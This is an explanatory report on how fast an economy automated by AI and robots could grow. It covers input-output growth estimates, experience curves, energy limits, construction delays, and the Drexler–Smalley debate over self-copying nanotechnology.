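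These delays lower the rate at wartime-style use to 0.59, or doubling in 1.2 years. Slower construction would reduce the rate more. Without allowing for depletion, an average wait of two years for buildings and six months for equipment lowers the rate from 0.79 to 0.46.

In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder gave each industry its own lag and got 0.68, compared with 0.63 from the simpler method. For the higher figure, Binder assumed that permits take no time and that builders always match the fastest construction yet demonstrated.

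The calculation so far assumes that the economy reinvests everything it makes. To allow for consumption, Binder uses a standard model of saving in which growth equals (r − ρ)/η. Here r is the growth rate with full reinvestment, ρ measures how much people prefer consumption now to consumption later, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. His results are consistent with a ρ of 0.10 and an η of 1.5, which reduce the growth rate from 0.59 to about 0.32. Doubling then takes about 2.2 years.

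At that rate, people reinvest a little over half of what is left after materials and wear, far more than they do now. Binder notes that Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce and that most of their investment only replaces worn-out capital. If the owners of an automated economy reinvested just a fifth of its net output, the economy would grow at about 0.13 a year and take more than five years to double.

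Binder also gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output. That figure matches his growth rates before he accounts for depletion and construction lags, so 2.2 years is the more complete estimate.

### Growth without fossil fuels

Binder also calculated growth rates for an economy that runs entirely on electricity. Electric motors waste less energy than engines, so he replaced every three units of fossil fuel energy with one unit of electricity. The table assumes wartime-style plant use and includes the cost of robots and computing, but not construction lags or consumption.

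| Power source | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's costs | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Solar without storage, 2030 costs | 0.68 | 1.0 years |
| Wind, 2030 costs | 0.65 | 1.1 years |
| Fossil fuels, if oil and gas need five times the capital | 0.58 | 1.2 years |
| Nuclear, 2030 costs | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| Solar with four hours of batteries, 2030 costs | 0.45 | 1.5 years |

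At 2023 costs, solar power with batteries gives a rate of only 0.37, or doubling in 1.9 years. This may be optimistic because, as Binder acknowledges, four hours of storage is not enough for a reliable supply. Nuclear plants need no batteries, but they now take many years to build, and the table does not include that delay.

The main estimate of 0.59 makes only a small allowance for giving up fossil fuels. Binder accounts for both poorer ores and the switch to renewable power by doubling the capital needed for mining and fuel production, which lowers the rate by 0.09. Replacing fossil fuels with solar power and batteries lowers it by 0.34. Without storage, the reduction from solar or wind power is much closer to 0.09, but factories would have to stop whenever power was unavailable.

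The cost of clean, reliable power matters about as much as how intensively the factories run. With Binder's construction lags, solar power and batteries at 2030 costs would support a growth rate of about 0.40 per year, which means doubling in 1.7 years. If people also consumed half the net output, doubling would take about three and a half years.

### Why growth would start more slowly

An economy can grow at its Von Neumann rate only once it has the right mix of industries, and the US economy is far from that mix. It produces too little machinery and metal, and too many consumer goods and services.

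| Industry | Share of output today | Share in the fastest-growing mix |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |

The two-industry economy shows why the mix of machines matters. Suppose it has the same $200 million of machines, but $150 million are in metal plants and only $50 million are in machine factories. The factories can make just $50 million of new machines a year, while $20 million wear out, so total capital grows by 15 per cent in the first year instead of 40 per cent. Two thirds of the metal plants' capacity stands idle. But if all the new machines go to the machine factories, those factories nearly double their equipment within a year, and the economy soon approaches its full growth rate.

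Binder first estimates the length of this transition with his simple model of an automated sector that outside investors start up. If the sector receives a fixed share i of the ordinary economy's output Y and grows at the rate r through reinvestment, its capital K changes according to

dK/dt = rK + iY

If the sector starts from nothing, it has K = (iY/r)(e^(rt) − 1) after t years. Let k be the amount of capital it takes to produce one dollar of output a year. Total output has doubled when the automated sector produces as much as the ordinary economy, which happens when K = kY. The time this takes is

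t = ln(1 + rk/i)/r

For example, suppose the sector grows at 0.6 a year, needs three dollars of capital per dollar of yearly output, and receives 13 per cent of the ordinary economy's output. Then rk/i is 0.6 × 3/0.13, or about 13.8. Adding 1 and taking the natural logarithm gives 2.7, and dividing by 0.6 gives 4.5 years. Thirteen per cent is roughly the share of US output that now goes into buildings, equipment and housing, so it is about as much as investors could divert without cutting consumption.

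| Share of output invested | Time to double at r = 0.6 | Time to double at r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 4.5 years | 6.9 years |
| 1% | 8.7 years | 15 years |
| 0.1% | 12.5 years | 23 years |

With r at 0.6, cutting the investment by more than 99% lengthens the time by a factor of less than three. A small group of investors, or a small country that attracted them, could therefore start the process. The sector's own growth rate matters more, and halving it adds years to every result.

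The formula treats every dollar of investment as equally useful, but investors cannot buy machine tools that nobody has made. Binder's fuller model therefore follows 71 industries, each limited by the plants it already has. An imaginary planner decides where new capital goes, while consumption stays at today's level so that nobody becomes poorer.

The planner's final goal makes little difference to the early years. Even someone who mainly wants more houses in twenty years should first expand the industries that make machinery and materials, and turn to houses only near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because the plan resembles a long journey in which it is faster to drive to the motorway first.

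In the model, machinery and metal production double within months because they start small. Electricity and other utilities take much longer because they are already a large part of the economy and new power plants need a lot of capital. Binder uses the output of utilities to measure the size of the whole economy, since every industry needs energy. He avoids gross domestic product because the prices of manufactured goods would collapse if machines made everything.

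With wartime-style plant use, no construction lags and as much reinvestment as possible, utilities take 2.4 years to double for the first time. More realistic assumptions give longer times.

| Maximum share of output invested | Average construction lag | First doubling of utilities | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Half a year | 4.3 years | 2.3 more years |
| 50% | One year | 5.8 years | 2.6 more years |
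| 30% | Half a year | 5.3 years | 3.2 more years |

The second doubling is faster because by then the economy has moved most of the way to its fastest-growing mix. Binder summarises the result as electricity generation taking about four years to double and another two to double again.

These times depend on plants running around the clock from the first day. If plants kept their current hours, the first doubling would take 4.3 years, even with full reinvestment and no construction lags. Full reinvestment is also unrealistic over several years. With consumption fixed, investment passes 60 per cent of output by the second year and approaches 90 per cent by the fourth, and Binder does not expect any real economy to hold consumption down for that long.

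The model also starts with automation that already works everywhere, so it leaves out the time firms would need to learn to build and run automated plants. But the economy may already be making more machinery and electricity by the time AGI arrives, which would shorten the transition. Binder does not estimate either effect.

On these figures, total output would not double yearly in the first years of the robot stage, even if the number of robots grew much faster than that. Energy output would take four to six years to double, an average growth rate of about 0.12 to 0.17 a year. That is still several times the world economy's current growth rate.

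### How far the data can be trusted

Input-output tables have worked well for short-term forecasting. In 1945, Leontief used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and according to Binder his projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. Forecasting an automated economy is much harder, because machinery's share of output would have to rise about sixteenfold. The tables record what an average plant buys today, and plants built in such numbers might face shortages that existing plants have not.

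A reader of Binder's work argued that advanced computer chips might be the main bottleneck, because the industry is so complex and its equipment takes so long to deliver. Binder replied that chips are only a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that producing more equipment could compensate for long delivery times. But he accepted that a broad industry category could hide a chip bottleneck.

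Binder's data on capital cover only about 70 broad groups of industries, so he has to assume that a chip factory needs as much capital per dollar of output as the rest of its group. Chip factories are among the most expensive plants in the world, so his calculation probably understates the capital needed to double their output. This error would matter much more if AI needed far more computing power than he assumes.

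Holding production methods fixed also makes some of Binder's estimates too low. Today's factories have offices, car parks and layouts that only human workers need. He estimates that redesigned production could raise the maximum growth rate to between 1 and 2 a year.

The calculation assumes that machines will be able to do all the work, so it cannot show whether this is true. Vasco Grilo, who shared Forethought's interview with Binder on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2026, fairly commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. Binder writes in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen, which he calls a claim about technology rather than economics.

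Input-output data alone can't show that industry would double every year, because growth also depends on how much the owners of the machines choose to reinvest. At present, firms build factories because they expect somebody to buy the products. One reader asked who would want so many more goods if people stayed in control of the economy. Others replied that governments might keep expanding industry for an arms race, or to remake the world according to an ideology.

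Binder's argument that countries would reinvest heavily relies mainly on competition. If two countries of equal size could each grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would be more than twice the size of the second after two years. This gives rivals a strong reason to reinvest, but they could also agree to limit expansion. A country without serious rivals would feel less pressure. Binder doubts that such limits would last, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and the country that allowed it would soon be far richer than the others.

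Economic theory supports the central mechanism. Trammell and Korinek's review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised September 2025) examines what happens when machines can replace workers. In one of their models, capital grows at a rate of sA − d, where s is the share of output saved, A is how many machines one machine can build in a year, and d is the rate of wear. If all output is saved, the rate is A − d, which is in effect what Binder's 0.61 measures for US industry. Trammell and Korinek conclude that full automation of production would dramatically raise growth under almost any standard assumptions, but they give no probability that it will happen.

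They also explain why scarce resources might slow growth only gradually. Less than 5 per cent of income now goes to natural resources. If the share stayed at 5 per cent as the economy grew, each doubling of capital would lower the output of a typical machine by only about 3.4 per cent, and after ten doublings a machine would produce about 30 per cent less than at the start. Growth would eventually stop if technology never improved, but industry could first become hundreds of times larger. Binder's figures for oil, however, show that a single resource could run short after only one or two doublings.

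Trammell and Korinek find that if machines kept improving, people would not normally reduce their saving fast enough to prevent growth from accelerating. But Binder's estimates assume that machines do not improve, so a fall in saving would lower his growth rate with no improvement to offset it.

Trammell and Korinek also looked for early signs of an explosion. One of the two examined the supply chains for robots and computer equipment and found little evidence that machines were beginning to drive their own growth. Based on Binder's argument, we would expect this result while people still do most of the work, so it is evidence about timing more than about how fast industry could grow after full automation.

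## How quickly would growth speed up once robots build robots?

The doubling time of one year assumes that robot factories use today's technology. If the technology never improved, every doubling would take as long as the last. But if machines became twice as easy to make, the same number of machines could build twice as many new ones in a year. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that halving the cost of machines doubles the growth rate. A rate of 0.69 a year would rise to 1.39, and the doubling time would fall from a year to six months.

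Falling costs would double the growth rate only if nearly everything in the industrial loop got cheaper, including factories, machine tools, mines and power stations. In Binder's input-output calculation, with plants running as they do now, the economy grows at 0.56 a year when robots and computing have to be paid for and at 0.61 when they are free. Halving the price of robots alone would therefore add less than 0.05.

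### How costs fall with experience

An experience curve describes how a product's cost falls each time its cumulative production doubles. The engineer Theodore Wright noticed the pattern in aircraft manufacturing in 1936. As *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) explains, under Wright's law, cost is proportional to cumulative production raised to the power −α. Each doubling then multiplies the cost by 2^(−α), called the progress ratio. With a progress ratio of 0.8, every doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent, and the cost halves after about 3.1 doublings (1/α).

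Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy experience curve for robots, so they collected figures from other industries. Most come from *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013), which compiles cost and production data for 62 technologies. Others come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues.

| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost | Implied cost cut per doubling | Source |
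|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 | 7 to 50% | Nagy and colleagues |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 | 24 to 50% | Nagy and colleagues |
| Energy | 2 to 10 | 7 to 29% | Nagy and colleagues |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 | 13 to 29% | Nagy and colleagues |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 | 7 to 29% | Bloom, Jones and colleagues |
| Aggregate economy | 3 | 21% | Bloom, Jones and colleagues |
| Moore's law (computer chips) | 0.2 | 97% | Bloom, Jones and colleagues |
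| Robots | 1 | 50% | ARK Invest, an investment firm that gives no raw data |

From these figures, Davidson and Hadshar judge that the number of robots will probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. Their range excludes Moore's law, which they treat as an outlier, and the slow end of the figures for chemicals, energy and agriculture. The omission matters most for energy, because power stations are among the slowest parts of an automated economy to expand.

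The Moore's law figure relates chip progress to research effort, not to production. A reader of Davidson and Hadshar's forum version objected that the figure implied a 97 per cent cost cut with every doubling, when the usual cut for chips is 20 to 30 per cent. In the 2017 version of their paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues report that the measure of chip progress grew by 35 per cent a year while research productivity, meaning progress per unit of research effort, fell by 7 per cent. Dividing 7 by 35 gives 0.2, which means that doubling a chip's performance on this measure took only a fifth of a doubling in research effort, an increase of about 15 per cent.

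Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge in a footnote that the paper measures research, and they assume that research on robots will double whenever the number of robots does. The figures for agriculture and the aggregate economy are also based on research. Their middle assumption of three doublings therefore matches a research figure (3.4 in the 2017 version) rather than a production figure. The assumption is still reasonable, since *Economics of In-Space Industry and Competitiveness of Lunar-Derived Rocket Propellant* (2023) gives 0.8 as a common progress ratio in industry, which also means about three doublings, though ratios vary widely. For its own new industry it assumes 0.75, or 2.4 doublings, partly on the expectation that robots will become much more autonomous.

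### Does making more cause the fall in cost?

Costs might fall because people make more of a product, or because science and engineering advance anyway. Nagy and colleagues compared the two explanations by using the early years of each technology's record to predict the later ones. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but a rule under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year did almost as well. Production of most technologies had grown at a steady exponential rate, so the two rules made nearly the same predictions. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that the rules can be told apart only when production fluctuates a great deal.

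The two rules give different predictions for an industrial explosion. If production suddenly began doubling every few months, costs would fall much faster under Wright's law but at the same pace under the other rule. The closest historical test is the Second World War, when governments ordered huge quantities of weapons for reasons unrelated to cost. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) found that growing experience and outside technical progress contributed about equally to lowering costs.

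If experience accounts for only half of the usual fall in cost, robots that seem to need three doublings to halve their cost would need six. Outside progress would add little when doublings take weeks, unless AI also sped up research. Binder expects it would, because AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones within a few doublings.

### The arithmetic of acceleration

On the middle assumption, each doubling takes about 79 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the second takes nine and a half months and the fourth takes six.

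| Doublings completed | Size of the stock | Years elapsed | Time for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 year |
| 3 | 8 | 2.4 | 6 months |
| 6 | 64 | 3.6 | 3 months |
| 9 | 512 | 4.2 | 6.5 weeks |
| 12 | 4,096 | 4.5 | 3 weeks |
| 17 | 131,072 | 4.8 | 1 week |

Doubling times shrink so quickly that an endless series of doublings would take 1/(1 − 0.794), or about 4.8, years. Nothing physical can grow without limit, so the pattern must break within five years. The total is two years if costs halve with every doubling, and 7.7 years if they halve every five doublings. If they halve every ten, the slow end for energy, it is about 15 years.

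The stock grows more than 100,000-fold before it doubles weekly. If costs halved with every doubling, it would need to grow only about 50-fold. If halving costs took five doublings, it would need to grow nearly 400 million-fold. Modest changes to the assumed experience curve therefore make an enormous difference to how large industry must become before it can grow that fast.

All these times assume that all output is reinvested. One of the original proposal's authors noted in the discussion of Davidson and Hadshar's forum version that each doubling would take five times as long if reinvestment stayed at today's level of one fifth of output. The middle case would then last 24 years instead of 4.8.

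### How much room is there to grow?

One objection is that Earth might fill up with robots before they became good enough to double their numbers in days. In response, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how many robots the planet could support. They expect energy to run short before raw materials, because something with human abilities can be made from abundant elements such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen, as the human body is.

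Earth receives about 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight. Five per cent of that, 10^16 watts, could power 10^14 (100 trillion) robots as efficient as the human body, which runs on about 100 watts. Fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots existed when Davidson and Hadshar wrote, so production could grow a billion-fold, or nine orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

If it takes three doublings to halve the cost, it takes three orders of magnitude of growth to cut the cost tenfold. Nine orders of magnitude of growth would therefore cut the cost, and with it the doubling time, a thousandfold, from a year to about nine hours. If each tenfold cut took five orders of magnitude, the doubling time would fall to about six days, and if it took only one, to a small fraction of a second. Davidson and Hadshar don't predict doublings that fast, but they use the calculation to argue that growth could become as fast as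 that of small animal populations before Earth ran out of room.

This result depends mainly on the starting point. The count of 100,000 consists mostly of companion and social robots such as SoftBank's Pepper, which could not have rebuilt an economy. Even 10 billion humanoids at 100 watts each would use only about 5 per cent of the energy the world uses now. Robots would therefore go through five of the nine orders of magnitude of growth before they added much to industry's total size. The one-year doubling time, by contrast, came from the whole stock of manufacturing capital, which is already very large.

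As a sensitivity check, the same calculation can start from today's energy use instead of the number of humanoids. People now use energy at a rate equal to about 0.01 per cent of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Using 5 per cent would be about 500 times as much, which leaves room for about nine doublings.

| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Final doubling time, starting from 100,000 humanoids | Final doubling time, starting from today's energy use |
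|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 days | 3.5 months |
| 3 | 9 hours | 6.5 weeks |
| 1 | 0.03 seconds | 18 hours |

On the middle assumption, industry would still take six or seven weeks to double when it reached the energy limit. To reach weekly doubling through experience alone, it would need about 13 times the sunlight that strikes Earth. More efficient machines would let industry grow further, but halving the energy each one needs allows only one more doubling.

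Nine doublings of the stock may bring fewer than nine doublings of experience, measured by cumulative production. Suppose manufacturers have built 300 cranes and 100 are still in use. Doubling the number in use takes 100 more, which raises cumulative production from 300 to 400, about 0.4 of a doubling. Later doublings of the stock would each bring closer to a full doubling of experience, but old industries would learn more slowly at first than new ones such as humanoid robots.

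Davidson and Hadshar write in a footnote that the closer industry is to Earth's limits when the explosion begins, the less time growth has to accelerate and the lower its peak rate will be.

### Would smarter machines learn faster?

Experience curves measure how quickly people learn, but superintelligent AI might learn more from each machine it builds. A reader of Davidson and Hadshar's forum version argued that this would make the curve steeper. One author replied that it would more likely bring a one-time gain. If AI learned ten times as much per robot, it would reach the same speed with 10 billion robots that people would reach with 100 billion, and costs would then fall at the usual rate. On the middle assumption, ten times the experience divides the doubling time by about 2.2.

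The reader answered by imagining ten-year-olds running a robot company. More practice would probably never make their robots as cheap as a professional firm's. The author agreed that the children's costs would stop falling, and suggested that human costs might also level off while AI's kept falling. The reader also cited firewood, whose cost probably changed little over a very long period, even as production grew vastly, until people mechanised logging.

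The author then conceded that AI might find better ways to organise research, much as the scientific method improved on trial and error, and might learn 10,000 times as much from each unit. That would cut a one-year doubling time to about 17 days without any growth in energy use. Neither side had evidence for the size of the effect. This is still the most plausible way for industry to grow much faster than the energy check suggests, because improving designs takes far less energy than building more machines.

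Intelligence helps less if one type of physical capital gets cheaper only slowly as more of it is built and has no good substitute. Davidson and Hadshar call this a big uncertainty in their calculation, since it could slow the whole expansion. Suppose half of the original cost of new capacity is for buildings that never get cheaper, while the other half follows the middle assumption. After nine doublings, new capacity still costs 56 per cent of what it did at first, so the doubling time has fallen only to about seven months, and it could never fall below six. If a tenth of the original cost is fixed instead, the doubling time after nine doublings is about two and a half months.

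Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate how much US business productivity would have grown if no more tasks had been automated after 1950. In their preliminary figures, 87 per cent of the growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared, even with machines improving as fast as they did. Most of the gain came from giving machines more tasks. Once machines do every task, that source of growth is gone, and growth depends more on the slowest-improving machines.

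### Faster growth without new inventions

In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder examined how fast an automated economy could grow by choosing the best current or past production methods. He estimated a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, which means doubling in four to eight months.

He is most confident in the gain from automated firms dropping what only human workers need, such as offices, payroll departments, driver's cabs and staff toilets. This raises the maximum growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 a year. Closing part of the gap between average and excellent plants adds a little more.

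Machines could also be cheaper and less durable. A machine that lasts 30 years makes sense when the economy grows slowly. But an economy that doubles every year grows more than a billion-fold in that time, so the machine does nearly all its work when it is a negligible part of industry. It would be better to build a cheaper machine that wears out sooner and use the savings to expand now. Binder is less sure how far this could go. His upper estimates rely on the AI model Claude's judgement of how much each kind of equipment could be simplified, and no measurements support that judgement.

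Cheap labour also changes which production methods are best. Binder estimates that robots and computing would do a person's work for about 8 per cent of the present wage. Factories could then use more labour and fewer specialised machines, as they did before wages rose. In his example, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers might need less capital per tonne than a 2017 mill with five. The older design is therefore a good choice if robots replace expensive workers.

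To measure this, Binder combined input-output tables from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. He found 97 industries whose products were similar enough to compare and had a computer choose which year's method was best for each. Robots and computers always came from the 2017 economy, the only one able to make them. The table assumes wartime-style plant use and very fast construction.

| Production methods | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
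|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Without offices and other human needs | 0.88 | 9 months |
| Also with older methods for the most comparable goods | 1.12 | 7 months |
| 2017 methods with all four changes (no human needs, better management, cheaper machines, more labour) | 1.28 to 1.41 | 6 to 6.5 months |
| Older methods for all comparable goods, no human needs, better management, cheaper machines | 1.69 to 1.84 | 4.5 to 5 months |

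The 1.12 rate is the most dependable of the faster rates because the calculation behind it compares goods such as metals and electricity in physical units, and its only added assumption is that human needs are removed. Older, labour-heavy methods also make growth more sensitive to the price of robots. If robot labour cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, there would be much less reason to use them.

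Binder's figures still assume full reinvestment. If people consume as much as in his earlier saving model, growth rates of 1 to 2 per year fall to about 0.6 to 1.3, and doubling takes roughly seven to fourteen months. He also did not recalculate the effect of poorer ores and scarcer fuel to account for the new methods.

These changes would happen only once. A rise from 0.68 to 1.28 speeds up growth about as much as the experience curve would after nearly three doublings under the middle assumption. Adding the two gains together would double-count some of the improvement, because better factory layouts and simpler machines are part of why costs fall with experience.

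Binder's historical tables also count against Davidson and Hadshar's argument. They imply that the fastest the US economy could grow if labour were free has more than halved since 1947, despite seven decades of manufacturing experience. Companies used that experience largely to replace workers with machines, which made products cheaper but increased the capital needed to make them. In an automated economy labour is already cheap, so only improvements that save capital would speed up growth much. Past falls in price therefore probably overstate how quickly the growth of robot factories would speed up at first. Engineers would have a strong reason to save capital once robots did the work, but there is no experience curve for an economy with that incentive.

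### Why delays matter more as growth quickens

Cheaper machines do not help while they wait in an unfinished factory. Let r be the growth rate without any delay and L the average wait, in years, before new capital starts working. The actual growth rate g then satisfies

g = r × e^(−gL)

Machines that start work today were made L years ago, and the faster industry grows, the smaller it was then. The table compares values of six months and one month for L.

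| Doubling time with no delay | With a six-month wait | With a one-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 16 months | 13 months |
| 6 months | 9 months | 7 months |
| 3 months | 6 months | 3.6 months |
| 6.5 weeks | 4 months | 2 months |
| 1 week | 8.5 weeks | 20 days |

When growth is slow, halving the cost of capital nearly doubles the growth rate. When the wait is much longer than the doubling time, the growth rate rises only logarithmically as capital gets cheaper, and shortening the wait speeds up growth more than making machines cheaper does.

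Delays also remove the five-year limit on the total time the doublings take. If the delay stays at six months, the first nine doublings under the middle assumption take about 6.7 years instead of 4.2. After that, doubling times shrink so slowly that the total time would grow without limit if the doublings continued forever.

Experience would shorten construction too, but some processes take time however cheap they become. Concrete has to harden, furnace linings have to cure, and new chip factories need time to reduce defects. Binder puts the production time for a wafer of advanced chips at about 90 days and assumes that AI could cut it to about 30. An industry that doubled every week would double about four times in those 30 days.

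## What does the nanotechnology stage require, and is it possible?

To continue an industrial explosion, nanoscale machines would have to copy themselves and build the rest of a modern economy, including its power stations and computer chips.

In one passage, Davidson and Hadshar describe these machines as working on an "atomic scale", which is a much stronger claim than saying they are small. Bacteria show that very small things can copy themselves, but scientists still disagree about whether machines could build ordinary products by placing molecules with atomic precision.

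### What counts as nanotechnology

Nanotechnology, broadly defined, is research and engineering at scales of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). The US government's similarly broad definition, which appears in the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), covers carbon nanotubes and microscopes that can move single atoms. In a mid-2010s review, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy distinguished this broad field from atomically precise manufacturing, which would build large objects from a digital design.

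| Meaning | Does it copy itself? | Could it build the rest of the economy? |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology in the broad sense, such as carbon nanotubes | No | No |
| Engineered biology, such as redesigned microbes or insects | Yes | Nobody has shown that it could |
| Microscopic assemblers, proposed in 1986 | In theory | In theory |
| Desktop factories with atomic precision, proposed in 1992 | In theory | In theory, from a limited range of materials |

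The nanotechnology stage that Davidson and Hadshar describe requires machines that can both copy themselves and build other machines, but it does not require atomic precision. They suggest two ways to control such machines. One is a kind of instinct that makes the machines stop copying themselves under certain conditions and start building more complex machines. The other is to have them take instructions from AI. Existing animals are badly suited to taking instructions. A fruit fly's brain has no equivalent of the machine code that lets a computer chip run any program written in it, so an AI could not tell a fly to build a gearbox.

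### Drexler's proposals

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed the assembler, a machine smaller than a living cell. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes his description. The assembler would be a box with a stubby robot arm about a hundred atoms long. Conveyors would bring molecules, a tape would supply instructions, and the arm would add a few atoms at a time to whatever it was building. Drexler estimated that a complete self-copying system, with several arms and a simple computer, would need fewer than 150 million atoms.

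Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) describes a factory that fits on a desk. Its machines stay in place, and none can copy itself alone, but together they could make all the parts of another factory, as a set of robot factories would in the second stage. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that atomically precise manufacturing does not include a "universal assembler" that could make any possible object.

Both designs rely on mechanosynthesis, in which a machine brings reactive molecules together at a chosen spot. In a flask, molecules collide at random, so chemists must choose ones that react only in the right places. In Drexler's factory, an arm would press a molecular tool, loaded with a few atoms, against the object being built. The atoms would bond to the object, and the arm would swap the empty tool for a loaded one. Freitas and Merkle describe an arm from *Nanosystems* that is 100 nanometres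 long and has about 4 million atoms in 49 parts, excluding its base.

### How steady the arm must be

Heat makes every molecule shake, and an arm that shakes too much will put atoms in the wrong place. Its tip typically strays by √(k_BT/k), where T is the temperature, k_B is Boltzmann's constant and k is the arm's stiffness. Drexler, in *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing*, uses a stiffness of 20 newtons per metre, which means the tip strays by about 0.014 nanometres at room temperature. His typical tolerance is about 0.15 nanometres, roughly the length of a bond between two carbon atoms.

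To stray that far, the arm needs an energy of ½kx², where x is the distance, or about 54 times k_BT. The chance that random motion supplies an energy E falls roughly as e^(−E/k_BT), which gives about 3 in 10^24 for this arm and about one in a million for an arm a quarter as stiff. Drexler therefore bases his designs on stiff, diamond-like materials instead of flexible ones such as proteins. For the machinery as a whole, he gives a more cautious example of one error in 10^15 operations.

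A simple self-copying machine could tolerate more errors. According to Freitas and Merkle, the smallest assembler in *Nanosystems* has about 20 million atoms and could work with one error in 100 million operations. The table shows why the error rate could not be much higher, assuming each operation adds one atom and any error ruins the copy.

| Error rate | Average errors per copy | Copies without an error |
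|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 20 | 2 in a billion |
| One in 100 million | 0.2 | 82% |
| One in 10^15 | 0.00000002 | Practically all |

Larger products would contain errors even at the lowest rate. A kilogram of carbon has about 5 × 10^25 atoms, so one error in 10^15 would leave 50 billion atoms out of place. A large machine would need spare components to keep working when some failed, and Drexler's designs include them.

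### From molecules to large products

At a million atoms a second, one arm would need more than a billion years to build a gram of product, according to *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*. Placing a kilogram of carbon in an hour at that speed would take about 1.4 × 10^16 arms. But if each arm and its supports contained 10 million atoms, the arms and supports together would weigh only about 3 grams.

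A small amount of nanomachinery could process a lot of material because smaller parts complete each movement in less time. Mechanical parts can travel at about the same speed whatever their size, so an arm a millionth as long completes a stroke in a millionth of the time. Many tiny arms with the same total mass as one large arm can therefore process a million times as much material per hour.

This million-fold gain applies only to the smallest machines. Larger and slower ones must join the tiny blocks into bigger blocks, and the bigger blocks into a product, which Drexler calls convergent assembly. If robots assembled a car from a thousand pieces, and smaller robots assembled each piece from a thousand smaller ones, ten such levels would be enough to go from molecules to the car. Because the last level limits the factory's speed, Drexler expects the whole factory to process material at about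 the same rate, relative to its mass, as final assembly does in an ordinary factory.

Freitas and Merkle describe a 1992 design for a factory weighing about a kilogram that would take in small organic molecules and make a one-kilogram object in about an hour. The factory could copy itself, also in about an hour, if it could make all its own parts, including motors, a power supply, cooling and equipment for purifying the raw material.

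### Fat fingers, sticky fingers and water

Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, thought such machines were impossible, and made two objections in a 2001 *Scientific American* article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*. The first was the "fat fingers" problem. He argued that in an ordinary reaction, 5 to 15 atoms move together in a space about a nanometre across. An assembler would need many manipulators to control them all, but the manipulators are also made of atoms, so they would not fit. The second was the "sticky fingers" problem. An atom would bond to the manipulator, which often could not release it in the right place.

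In the exchange of letters that Baum (2003) introduces in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, Drexler replied that his machines have no such fingers. His arm would position a whole molecule, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours and so do not need to be held separately. Freitas and Merkle, who support his proposals, add that many reactions involve only two reactants, so one can sit on a surface while a single tip brings the other. Stickiness is then a problem only if the atoms bond more strongly to the tool than to the object, so engineers would have to choose tools that bond to the atoms more weakly than the object does.

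Smalley made a better argument in the letters. If assemblers used something like enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, they would have to work in water. They could then make roughly what living things make, but not crystals of silicon, steel, copper or aluminium. If they worked without water, they would need a kind of precise chemistry that chemists had failed to find for centuries.

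Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Chemists already make diamond, metals and semiconductors without water by depositing them from vapour, and he argued that a machine that controlled where molecules met would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. He expected the list of reactions that worked reliably to be "a very, very short list".

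The finger objections would rule out a machine that grips every atom separately, which Drexler never proposed. Philip Moriarty, a physicist who works on moving atoms with microscopes, also thought Smalley had misunderstood key aspects of mechanosynthesis, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*. The argument about water would rule out Drexler's factories if nobody could find a dry substitute for enzymes, but it would not rule out engineered biology.

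The short list of reactions is the most serious problem for the three-stage model. A few reliable reactions might be enough to build a stiff arm, but a factory that copies itself also needs electrical parts and molecular filters, and to supply an economy it would have to make a far wider range of products. Only experiments can show how many reactions work.

### The 2006 assessment

The US Congress asked for a study of whether molecules that assemble themselves could be useful in manufacturing. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) concluded that they could be useful for making materials and moderately complex devices. The report also considered the much more ambitious factories Drexler proposed.

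It found no physical barrier to shaping matter at the scale of atoms. It calculated that industry would reach that scale in about 40 years if the smallest features in large-scale chip manufacturing kept halving about every five years. But it noted that transistors would stop working before they became that small, so chipmakers might lose their reason to keep shrinking them.

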